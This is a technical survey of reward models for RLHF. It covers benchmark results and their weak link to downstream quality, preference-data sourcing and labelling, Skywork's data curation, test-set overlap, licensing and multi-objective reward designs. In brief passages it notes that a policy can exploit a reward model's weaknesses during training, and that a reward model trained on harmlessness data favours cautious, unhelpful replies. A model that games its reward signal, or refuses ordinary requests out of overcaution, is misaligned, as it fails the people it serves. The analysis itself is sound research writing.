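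An undated Stanford record of 188 models' results on RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, marks it as not saturated, meaning scores still have some room to rise. The highest score Liu and colleagues report is 86.5, for an experimental version of their 8B model with extra training data. A general-purpose chat model acting as a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5 overall and 89.8 in math, well above the math score of any reward model in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and current chat models would probably do better.

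### Other benchmarks give different rankings

Several other benchmarks appeared after RewardBench began to saturate. Zhou and colleagues built RMB from 3,197 real user prompts in 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. GPT-4 graded responses from 14 language models, and people agreed with its preferences about 75% to 78% of the time. RMB includes pairs of responses and longer lists, where the reward model must score the winning response above every losing one. JudgeBench, which Liu and colleagues use in their tests, takes its pairs from difficult evaluations of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

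Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The preference part consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from five standard tests. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from one language model, and a program checks which responses are right.

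| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 57.8 | 63.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.4 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 64.6 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 62.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 |
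| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 86.4 | 80.0 |

In scores collected by Liu and colleagues, Skywork's 1B model is five points behind INF-ORM, a model 70 times larger, on RewardBench, but beats it on both parts of PPE and by six points on RMB. They also compared 31 open reward models and found that higher RewardBench scores, from about 80 to over 90, did not consistently come with higher scores on the newer benchmarks. Among the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data, so much of the apparent progress came from variations on one recipe. Liu and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion because their own new models do best on the newer tests, but groups with no stake in those models had already questioned RewardBench.

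Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores across 17 of their own reward models, but those models ranged from good to useless and included some deliberately trained on reversed labels. Almost any sensible test can distinguish a good reward model from a broken one. Among models near the top, differences in the test material and in fit to a particular benchmark matter much more. Malik and colleagues also found weaker agreement between the two benchmarks for other developers' models, and they suggest that developers may have tuned to the original RewardBench.

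Software faults can also distort a ranking. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the first version of Skywork's Gemma-2-27B model scored 60.2 on RMB, while its 8B Llama counterpart scored 69.3. Liu and colleagues later reported 69.4 for the second Gemma version and 66.6 for the second Llama version. The two Gemma versions are only half a point apart on RewardBench 2, so the attention bug that affects the Gemma model under default settings, rather than better training, may explain part of the nine-point gain on RMB.

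### Whether higher scores lead to better responses

When Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, they said that the link between its scores and usefulness in RLHF still needed testing. The most direct test so far comes from Frick and colleagues, who trained nine policies, each with a different reward model. They sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts and scored them with each reward model. The highest-scoring response became the chosen response, and the rejected response came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for every reward model. The team then used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's pairs and put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes over six days.

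| Reward model used for training | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 |
| (no further training) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models did not improve the original policy. Among these top models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. For example, both Skywork models were near the top of RewardBench at the time but are in the lower group. Size did not guarantee success either, since the reward model with 340 billion parameters came last.

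This result is a good reason to distrust small differences on RewardBench, but it doesn't show that a higher score makes a reward model worse. The experiment had only nine reward models and one policy. The margin of error on each Arena score is about ten points, so the bottom four are effectively tied. Even with the 44-point gap between first and last, users would prefer the best policy to the worst only about 56% of the time. If the attention bug affected Skywork's Gemma model here too, it would have lowered the correlation.

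Frick and colleagues then looked for measurements that would have predicted the votes. Accuracy on their own human preference data did best, with a correlation of 0.77. With nine data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measurements on the same nine results, which tends to inflate the highest correlation. The preference data and the votes both come from Chatbot Arena users, so the correlation may be lower for a product with a different audience.

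Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's ability to rank 20 chatbots in the right overall order had almost no relation to the votes, so getting individual comparisons right seems to matter more. They found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average did, and suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

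Best-of-N is easier to test because it doesn't require training the policy. Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose among five responses and measured how good their choices were on three outside tests. RewardBench rankings correlated poorly with the results, while RMB rankings correlated positively. RMB's lists generally predicted the results better than its pairs.

Malik and colleagues ran a much larger version with 113 reward models. They took prompts from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat, and drew 16 responses to each prompt from Tülu 3 8B SFT. They then calculated test results for each reward model using only the response it scored highest for each prompt. The average result had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The Factuality domain had the strongest link, and the math domain predicted results in mathematics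 and coding especially well.

The figure depends on the choice of language model and on the wide range of reward models. The team deliberately used a fairly weak language model to write the responses, because stronger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference. Malik and colleagues list best-of-16 results for 17 reward models, and the correlation across all 17 works out at about 0.92. Without the three weakest, it falls to about 0.66. One reward model scored 66.7 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 50.0 in best-of-16, while another scored 60.0 and averaged 53.6. The benchmark predicts the results of reinforcement learning much less well.

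### Preferences that vary with the request

All of these benchmarks assume that some responses are better than others for everyone, but one person may want a technical answer and another a plain one. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to such preferences. Each of its 1,097 items has four acceptable responses in different styles, along with prompts written to make each one the best choice in turn. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop. A reward model that always favours the same style gets only one of the four right.

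Qwen3-235B, a large chat model that Zhou and Li prompted to rank the responses, did best of the 24 systems. It picked the intended response 49.27% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The best trained reward model, Skywork's 8B model built on Qwen3, scored 49.16%, and the Llama-based version that leads RewardBench 2 scored 46.62%. Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning. The Skywork Qwen3 model ranked all four responses identically across the three wordings 58% of the time, but Qwen3-235B did so only 16% of the time.

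Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and Zhou and Li don't report how often people would pick the intended response, so the true ceiling may be well below 100%. The low consistency does not depend on the labels, though, because a reward model that interprets the request correctly should rank the responses the same way for each wording. The result also fits the weak scores for precise instruction following on RewardBench 2. Current reward models seem better at identifying generally good answers than at identifying answers that meet a particular prompt's requirements.

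### Choosing a reward model

A high benchmark score is good evidence that a reward model works and can distinguish good responses from clearly bad ones, but it does not reliably show that the model is better than one that scores a point or two lower, or that it will improve a particular policy. Someone choosing a reward model can use RewardBench 2 to draw up a shortlist, focusing mainly on the domains that matter for the task and on any unusually low score.

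The final choice of reward model is best made by testing the candidates on responses from the policy they will judge. These responses are often more alike than those in a benchmark and may contain different kinds of errors. A few hundred labelled pairs are enough for a rough check. With 400 pairs, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Testing every candidate on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, and a best-of-16 trial on a sample of real prompts shows whether the highest-scoring responses are better. These checks require no training, but they can't show how the reward model will behave once a policy starts to optimise against it.

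## Assembling the preference data

A reward model learns which responses to favour from preference pairs, so much depends on who or what labelled the better response in each pair. In open datasets, paid annotators label some pairs, but the label often comes from GPT-4, an earlier reward model, or the way a developer constructed the pair. Most large datasets mix several of these sources.

### Where the pairs come from

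*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) describes how much work careful human labelling takes. Nvidia hired about 1,000 annotators through a contractor to rate responses to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online. At least three people scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. Agreement on helpfulness was poor at first, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.71 after the team clarified the guidelines, checked the work more closely and kept only the three ratings that agreed best for each response, and to 0.79 after they dropped the most disputed items. Part of this rise came from discarding ratings that disagreed. The team excluded about half of all ratings and kept 10,681 prompts, each with two rated responses.

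An AI judge works much faster than human annotators. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and GPT-4 rated every response for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Four responses make up to six pairs, and *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports getting 340,025 pairs from the dataset after leaving out ties. But a reward model trained on such labels also learns GPT-4's mistakes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-4 scored only 86% on RewardBench and tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it.

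Developers can also make one response worse on purpose, which removes the need to compare the two afterwards. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to build pairs in which the worse response looks better, because language models that act as judges are often misled by length, specific-sounding detail and other surface features. For 3,062 of the 8,504 pairs, GPT-4 turned an instruction into a similar one and answered that, which gave a polished response to the wrong question. The good response was a plainer answer to the original instruction. For the other 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a response with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact or a missing part, and GPT-4 checked that it was wrong. The team also dropped every pair that two test judges both got right. Together, these checks removed about 60% of the material.

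WildGuardMix began as data for a safety filter. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) assembled harmful and harmless requests and had language models write both refusals and compliant responses to them. These responses can be turned into preference pairs by ranking the refusal higher when the request is harmful and the helpful answer higher when it is harmless.

Magpie produces preference data without human prompts or labels. An instruction-tuned model will write a plausible user request if it receives only its chat template up to the marker that starts the user's turn, and it can then answer that request. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 models wrote the requests and answers in the Magpie preference sets this way. The reward model ArmoRM scored five answers to each request, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected responses.

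### A large mixture: Preference 700K

Many early Llama-3 reward models were trained on a collection that Dong and colleagues released under the name RLHFlow. It combines eight public datasets, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the number of pairs from each. The average lengths below are in tokens and come from Dong and colleagues.

| Source | Pairs | Labels from | Chosen | Rejected |
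|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | GPT-4 | 280 | 211 |
| UltraInteract (reasoning problems) | 161,927 | GPT-4 | 397 | 417 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness data) | 115,396 | People | 82 | 74 |
| SHP (Reddit comments) | 93,301 | Reddit votes | 174 | 89 |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | People | 116 | 89 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | People | 70 | 75 |
| Distilabel-Capybara | 14,811 | GPT-4 | 348 | 402 |
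| Distilabel-Orca | 6,926 | GPT-4 | 165 | 261 |

The counts add up to 796,391 pairs, more than the dataset's name suggests. People labelled 34% of them and GPT-4 labelled 66%. UltraFeedback alone supplies 43%, so GPT-4's judgments of answer quality influence the result more than those of any group of people.

The winning Reddit comment is on average almost twice as long as the losing one, although Dong and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winner had more than twice the loser's score. A reward model could get many of these pairs right simply by favouring length, which is one risk of collecting preferences from the internet. To clean the collection, the team removed empty turns, labels that contradicted other information in the dataset, and pairs with nearly equal ratings, about 10% of the data in total.

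### How Skywork chose 80,000 pairs

Skywork instead made the dataset smaller for its first reward models. Liu and colleagues started with about 378,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, OffsetBias, WildGuardMix and four Magpie sets. Magpie made up about 93% of these pairs and would have outweighed the other sources, so the selection consisted mostly of removing Magpie pairs.

Liu and colleagues averaged ArmoRM's scores for the chosen and rejected responses in each Magpie pair. A high average means that ArmoRM scored both responses highly, regardless of the gap between them. Responses from Llama-3-8B, in the set called Magpie Air, often scored higher than responses from the 70B models. The researchers interpreted this as a bias in ArmoRM and corrected it by hand, subtracting 0.1 from every Air score and 0.05 from every score in the Llama-3-70B set. This put the sets in the order they expected. They report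 that the correction worked in practice and that they did not search for the best offsets.

They then took the top 30% of the maths pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs, and 10% of everything else. The paper describes this last group once as a sample and once as the top 10%, and Skywork's model card also describes it as a selection of top samples. Because of the offsets, only 42 of about 98,000 Air pairs were kept. Half of the 59,539 remaining Magpie pairs are maths, and only 794 are creative writing.

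From HelpSteer2 the team used the 7,221 pairs in which annotators had given one response a higher helpfulness score, and it kept OffsetBias whole.

Liu and colleagues filtered the WildGuardMix safety data in two stages. An early reward model, trained on the other sources, ranked the right response higher in most of the ordinary pairs, so they dropped the ordinary pairs as unnecessary. That left the adversarial pairs, whose prompts disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. Training on all of these reduced general accuracy by more than it improved safety, so the team kept only those the early model had ranked correctly. This improved safety with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere.

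This filter does the reverse of the one in OffsetBias, which threw out easy pairs. It probably helps because it removes mislabelled pairs, which have a large effect on the weights under the Bradley-Terry loss. But it also removes pairs that are correctly labelled and hard, and these are the ones from which the reward model had most to learn. The finished dataset has this composition:

| Source | Pairs | Labels from, according to Liu and colleagues |
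|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro (Llama-3.1-70B) | 29,682 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Ultra (Llama-3.1-405B) | 27,785 | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |
| Magpie Pro (Llama-3-70B) | 2,030 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Air (Llama-3-8B) | 42 | ArmoRM |
| Total | 81,973 | |

### Fewer pairs, higher scores

To test the selection, Liu and colleagues trained the same two base models on Preference 700K, on the full pool and on the final dataset. These are the RewardBench averages, with the scores for Chat Hard, the category of polished but wrong answers, in brackets:

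| Base model | Preference 700K | Full pool, 378K | Selected, 80K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.9 (67.3) | 91.8 (84.5) | 92.5 (87.3) |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 88.1 (71.7) | 92.6 (87.5) | 93.8 (91.4) |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the sources. The selection added only 0.7 and 1.2 points, not far above the noise, but getting the same accuracy from about a fifth of the data is still useful.

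Chat Hard accounts for about five of the nearly six points between the first and last columns, and OffsetBias is the likely reason. OffsetBias borrows its method for producing off-topic answers from LLMBar, a test set that also supplies pairs for Chat Hard. Park and colleagues tried their pairs on a Llama-3-8B reward model from the RLHFlow project, and the new version scored 81.8 on Chat Hard, up from 65.1. Learning to reject off-topic answers is useful, since people do not want polished answers to the wrong question. But the training and test pairs are made with the same method, so the score probably overstates how well the skill carries over to other kinds of misleading answers.

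Results on other benchmarks support this suspicion. For their second paper, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The one trained on Preference 700K averaged 68.7 on seven benchmarks, close to the 69.1 of Skywork's released 8B model (version 0.2). Skywork's model was more than seven points ahead on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, but behind on the other five. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can spot a small error when the wrong answer is longer or better formatted, it scored 64.7 against 72.1. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained with different settings, but it suggests that the advantage of Skywork's smaller dataset is largely limited to the two RewardBench tests.

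Malik and colleagues provide some outside support for the dataset on the second of these. In their training runs on an 8B base model, Skywork's data gave better results than the other preference mix.

### Who did the labelling

According to Liu and colleagues' description of their sources, ArmoRM labelled 73% of Skywork's 81,973 pairs, GPT-4 labelled 10% and people labelled 17%. The human share is probably smaller, because Skywork used the training part of WildGuardMix, which Rao and colleagues write was labelled by GPT-4. People labelled only the separate test set. If the WildGuardMix pairs are counted as GPT-4's, GPT-4 labelled 19% of Skywork's pairs and people labelled 9%, all of them from HelpSteer2. People did check a sample of 500 WildGuardMix training items. They agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of labels for whether a request was harmful and 95% for whether a response was a refusal, but only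 82% for whether a response was harmful.

ArmoRM's judgements also depend on GPT-4, because ArmoRM was trained on Preference 700K, and GPT-4 labelled two thirds of that dataset. GPT-4's preferences about answers can therefore pass to ArmoRM, then to Skywork's dataset, and then to the many later reward models that use it. These can include preferences that people don't share, and no one at any of these steps is in a position to notice them.

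The first Skywork models mostly predict which of two Llama-generated answers ArmoRM would score higher, so it is misleading to call them models of human preference without qualification. How well their predictions match what people prefer has to be tested separately against human choices. Both models agreed with fewer than 64% of the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o.

Human labels are an imperfect guide to quality, however, because people do not always choose the more accurate answer. When Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on 100,000 Arena votes, it agreed with the votes in PPE 69.4% of the time, more often than models trained on any of the other public datasets. But it averaged only 61.7 across all seven benchmarks, most of which test for correctness or safety. A reward model trained only on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons had the lowest average, 44.8.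 It agreed with the Arena votes just 41.9% of the time, presumably because it had learned to favour cautious, unhelpful replies.

### Test prompts in the training data

Shortly after the first Skywork models reached the top of RewardBench, the benchmark's maintainers told Skywork that about 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra seemed to overlap with the test. The overlap was accidental. The maintainers suspected that Llama-3.1-405B, which generated the Magpie Ultra prompts, had been trained on the test prompts and was reproducing them. This is plausible because some of RewardBench's prompts come from widely used training sets such as Alpaca.

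A script that looks for shared runs of seven to thirteen words found overlaps in other datasets too:

| Dataset | Overlapping training prompts | RewardBench prompts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |

For version 0.2, Skywork removed 4,957 pairs, all from Magpie Ultra, and retrained both reward models on the remaining 77,000. The 8B model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3, even though removing leaked test material should lower a score. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench, so training on them had lowered the scores, but say they have not examined the pairs closely enough to be sure.

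Their explanation is reasonable, since only the prompts overlapped. Llama wrote new answers and ArmoRM chose between them, so the pairs did not show which test response was correct. But the increases may not need this explanation, because they are about the size of the benchmark's standard error, and the retraining, unlike the original runs, used a validation set to decide when to stop. On the seven benchmarks in the second paper, the average rose from 70.5 to 71.2 for the 27B model but fell from 70.1 to 69.1 for the 8B model. The safest conclusion is that the overlap did not inflate Skywork's scores by much.

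The team's next step gives a better reason to doubt very high scores. It had several language models filter the dataset again, down to 66,000 pairs, and then added 20,000 Magpie pairs it had earlier rejected. The 27B model trained on the result scored 96.8. Liu and colleagues did not release it at the time because they could not tell whether the reward model had improved or merely fit the test better.

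### From 80,000 pairs to 26 million

Skywork's second generation of reward models started from the idea that much public preference data is useful but unreliably labeled. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts or responses in over 99% of the pairs. The team then built a two-stage process to decide which labels to trust.

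The first stage covered about a million pairs. For each pair, a language model first generated a description covering the type of task, whether the choice between the responses was objective, how controversial it was, what qualities the user would want, and how to judge this particular case. Human annotators then corrected the description and chose the better response. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult leading chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves. The team calls these human-checked labels "gold".

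Fewer than 20 people, including some of the paper's authors, did this work over about nine months. They completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week at 10 to 70 cents per pair. That makes roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, less than half a percent of the final dataset.

A group of language models labelled many more pairs, and the team calls these labels silver. It repeated the following loop eight times. It trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair, it then searched the unlabelled pool for pairs with similar prompts and descriptions, and it took more of them where the reward model had done badly. If the reward model gave the human choice a probability p, the number of new pairs was

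k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8 · (1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. A gold pair that the reward model got wrong brought in eight similar pairs. One that it got right with 60% confidence brought in four, and one with 90% confidence only one. New labelling effort therefore went where the reward model was weakest. The language models then labelled the new pairs with up to eight similar gold pairs in front of them as examples. Each model judged a pair several times, and the team combined the votes within each model and then across models.

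In the second stage, the team filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. It used two reward models, the best one from the first stage and another trained only on gold pairs. Language models judged a pair again only if the best reward model disagreed with its original label. A pair passed if its original label matched the gold reward model's choice and also that of either the best reward model or the language models.

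The team kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs. In one experiment, it also trained on the discarded pairs after swapping their chosen and rejected responses. The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 77,000 | 69.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 77,000 | 71.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open model | – | 73.8 |
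| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 26 million | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26 million | 77.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 26 million | 85.8 |
| The same 8B model with swapped pairs added | up to 40 million | 88.6 |

The curated data also worked on Gemma-2, where the 2B model averaged 74.0 and the 9B model averaged 82.8. The smallest Llama model, at 1B parameters, beat Skywork's own 27B model from the year before.

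Swapping the labels on the rejected pairs helped, which suggests that a large share of public preference labels are wrong, or at least at odds with what scores well on these benchmarks. The team had people check a sample. These reviewers agreed with the original label for 86% of the pairs that the two filters had kept, and with the swapped label for 92% of the pairs that the filters had reversed. With the first-generation Gemma-2-27B reward model as the filter, the figures were only 72% and 61%. Liu and colleagues caution that they did not study the rejected pairs thoroughly, and that some of those pairs were probably fine.

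### What the human labels contribute

More data did not help by itself. In tests on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. Combining nearly all the public datasets gave an average score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. But 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to beat the 70B INF-ORM.

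Curation by language models alone did not help much either. In the first round of the loop, it raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. The gap persisted over all eight rounds. Filtering with the best reward model and language models but no human labels reached 74.2. The full process reached 79.0, or 83.0 with swapped pairs included.

It would be easy to conclude that reward models need human judgement, but another experiment complicates this. The team gave the same annotators three comparable sets of pairs and changed how much help they had:

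| Labelling method | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.0 | |
| People see only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| People also see the language model's description of the pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| People follow the full protocol, with search engines and chatbots | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Unaided people were hardly more useful than language models alone. The gain of 0.4 points is within the noise, since reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand. Most of the benefit came from people who could look things up, run code and ask a chatbot. About three quarters of the pairs were objective, so these annotators often judged which answer was correct rather than which they liked.

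Language models alone matched 75% of the gold labels on objective pairs and 63% on subjective ones. Unaided people matched 81% and 76%, and language models with human guidance and retrieved examples matched 93% and 84%. People made the gold labels with AI assistance, which gives the last method an advantage, so these figures measure consistency with the labeling protocol more than correctness.

The protocol also limits whose preferences the data can contain. Annotators judged each pair by written guidelines instead of their own taste, prioritised objective and uncontroversial cases, and discarded pairs they could not decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences. The second generation therefore has a better claim than the first to reflect human judgement, but it is the judgement of a small team applying explicit standards with AI tools.

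The 8B reward model's performance also depends heavily on the language models that did most of the labelling. When the team had all of them vote directly on the seven benchmarks, the combined vote averaged 86.0, almost the same as the reward model's 85.8. To a large extent, the pipeline trained one small, fast model to reproduce the judgments of a group of models that is expensive to run.

Skywork tested the result outside the benchmarks. On a private set of human comparisons, the 8B model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, against 74.3% for GPT-4o. The team also used it to train a policy from Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 40.9 on four chat tests. The same training with the earlier Gemma-2-27B reward model gave 34.4. Because the developers ran all of these tests, independent results matter more. The second generation did poorly on RMGAP, Zhou and Li's test of preferences that vary with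 the request. This suggests a problem that better labels do not solve when every pair has one fixed preferred response.

### HelpSteer3 and a rival's comparison

Nvidia continued to rely on human annotators. For HelpSteer3-Preference, published in 2025, Wang and colleagues collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Software engineers judged the code, people with relevant degrees judged the science questions, and fluent speakers judged prompts in 13 languages other than English. Three to five people compared each pair. They could search the web but, unlike Skywork's annotators, could not use language models.

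The team trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct separately on its own data and on several other datasets, including Skywork's version 0.2. This comparison is fairer than most because only the data changed.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, all parts | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
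| INF-ORM's data | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 73.6 | 64.9 |

Training on HelpSteer2-Preference, which has about 9,000 human comparisons, gave better scores on both tests than training on Skywork's 77,000 mostly machine-labelled pairs. Nvidia made HelpSteer2-Preference, so it has an interest in this result, and JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so its scores have a standard error of about 2.5 points. Still, the result agrees with Skywork's later finding that more pairs do not make up for weaker labels.

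Liu and colleagues had less success with HelpSteer3. Their reward model trained on it averaged 68.2 on seven benchmarks, below the one trained on Preference 700K. However, they trained for one pass with 256 pairs per update, which gives at most about 160 updates on HelpSteer3 and roughly 3,000 on Preference 700K, so the HelpSteer3 model may have been undertrained. The low scores they report for HelpSteer2 and OffsetBias alone have the same problem.

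Nvidia's experiments also show how much a reward model depends on the instructions given to its annotators. The reward model trained only on the code comparisons scored 54.8 on the coding part of JudgeBench, not far above chance. Nvidia had asked its engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark tests only whether the program works. Both standards are reasonable for a programming assistant, but they lead to different preferences.

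Adding more parts of the dataset did not always help either. Training on all of them gave a lower score on each benchmark than training on the best single selection of parts. The English parts also made the reward model favour longer answers more than the multilingual part did. When wrong answers were rewritten to be longer, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8% for the model trained on the English parts, and from 84.7% to 78.3% for the one trained on the multilingual part.

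### Licences

A developer who wants to sell a product has to consider the licence terms of the data, the base model and the finished reward model. Human-labelled datasets usually have the simplest terms. Anthropic released HH-RLHF under the MIT licence, and Nvidia released all three HelpSteer datasets under CC-BY-4.0, which allows commercial use as long as the user credits the source.

Data from commercial chatbots is harder to clear for legal use. Wang and colleagues note that several providers forbid customers to use a model's output to develop competing models. This creates a legal risk for companies that train on UltraFeedback and similar datasets. The risk presumably extends to OffsetBias and anything else that GPT-4 wrote or labelled. To avoid this problem, Nvidia took only the users' side of the shared ChatGPT conversations and had its own model write new replies for the earlier turns.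 For HelpSteer3, it also signed an agreement with Mistral before publishing responses from two Mistral models.

Mixing datasets combines their restrictions. Skywork's community licence allows commercial use of its first-generation reward models, but it can't remove conditions that OpenAI, Meta or Google attach to the underlying material. For its 40 million pairs, Skywork used only sources whose terms allow redistribution, and it records each dataset's origin and licence. Anyone planning a commercial reward model should keep a similar record from the start, because it is very hard to work out afterwards which pairs shaped a finished model.

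## Designs beyond a single trained score

A preference pair records only which response won. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia's annotators also rated every response on five qualities and noted how strongly they preferred the better response and why. A plain Bradley-Terry reward model does not use these ratings, preference strengths or reasons, and its score does not show how certain it is or what it is based on. Researchers have tried to fix these limitations by changing what a reward model outputs. Several of their designs beat a plain reward model trained on the same data, but the gains are often small or limited to one benchmark.

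### Several scores instead of one

The simplest change is to give the reward head more outputs. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used five, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity:

r_k(x, y) = w_k · h(x, y) + b_k

Here k runs from 1 to 5, and h(x, y) is again the last token's hidden state. Training minimises the squared difference between each output and the human rating a_k, which lies between 0 and 4:

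L = Σ_k ( r_k(x, y) − a_k )²

This loss doesn't require a second response for comparison. It also gives the scores a fixed scale, since an output near 4 means annotators would call the response perfectly helpful. A developer can therefore keep every response with a helpfulness score above 3, which would be risky with Bradley-Terry scores.

Llama-3-70B trained this way scored 88.8 on RewardBench. The same base model scored 79.1 with the Open Assistant dataset and 73.9 with Anthropic's HH-RLHF, but these gaps probably reflect data quality more than the loss function.

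Wang and colleagues argue that training a reward model to predict separate scores reduces its bias toward length. Longer responses are better on average, so a model trained on pairs can learn to reward length itself. Predicting verbosity separately should help the model distinguish length from quality. The argument is plausible, but a later Nvidia experiment with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct doesn't support it. A reward model trained on all five ratings scored 92.4 on RewardBench, and one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0. The extra ratings may add little because they overlap. Correctness, for example, has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness. Reinforcement learning also requires a single number, so someone has to decide how to weight the five outputs.

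### Weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled most of Skywork's first dataset, sets these weights separately for each prompt. According to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), its developers froze a plain Llama-3-8B reward model that Dong and colleagues had trained and added a linear layer that predicts ratings for 19 attributes. Because the network was frozen, they could save its hidden states once and fit the layer by linear regression on a CPU.

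A second component, the gating network, turns the prompt into a set of weights that add up to one. The final score is the weighted sum

r(x, y) = g₁(x) · r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) · r₁₉(x, y)

Suppose the only attributes are helpfulness and safety. A detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and a refusal scores 0.2 and 0.9. With equal weights, both responses get 0.55. If the prompt asks how to kill a Python process, the gate might weight helpfulness at 0.9 and safety at 0.1. The answer then gets 0.83 and the refusal 0.27. For a prompt about breaking into a neighbour's house, weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety would give the answer 0.34 and the refusal 0.76.

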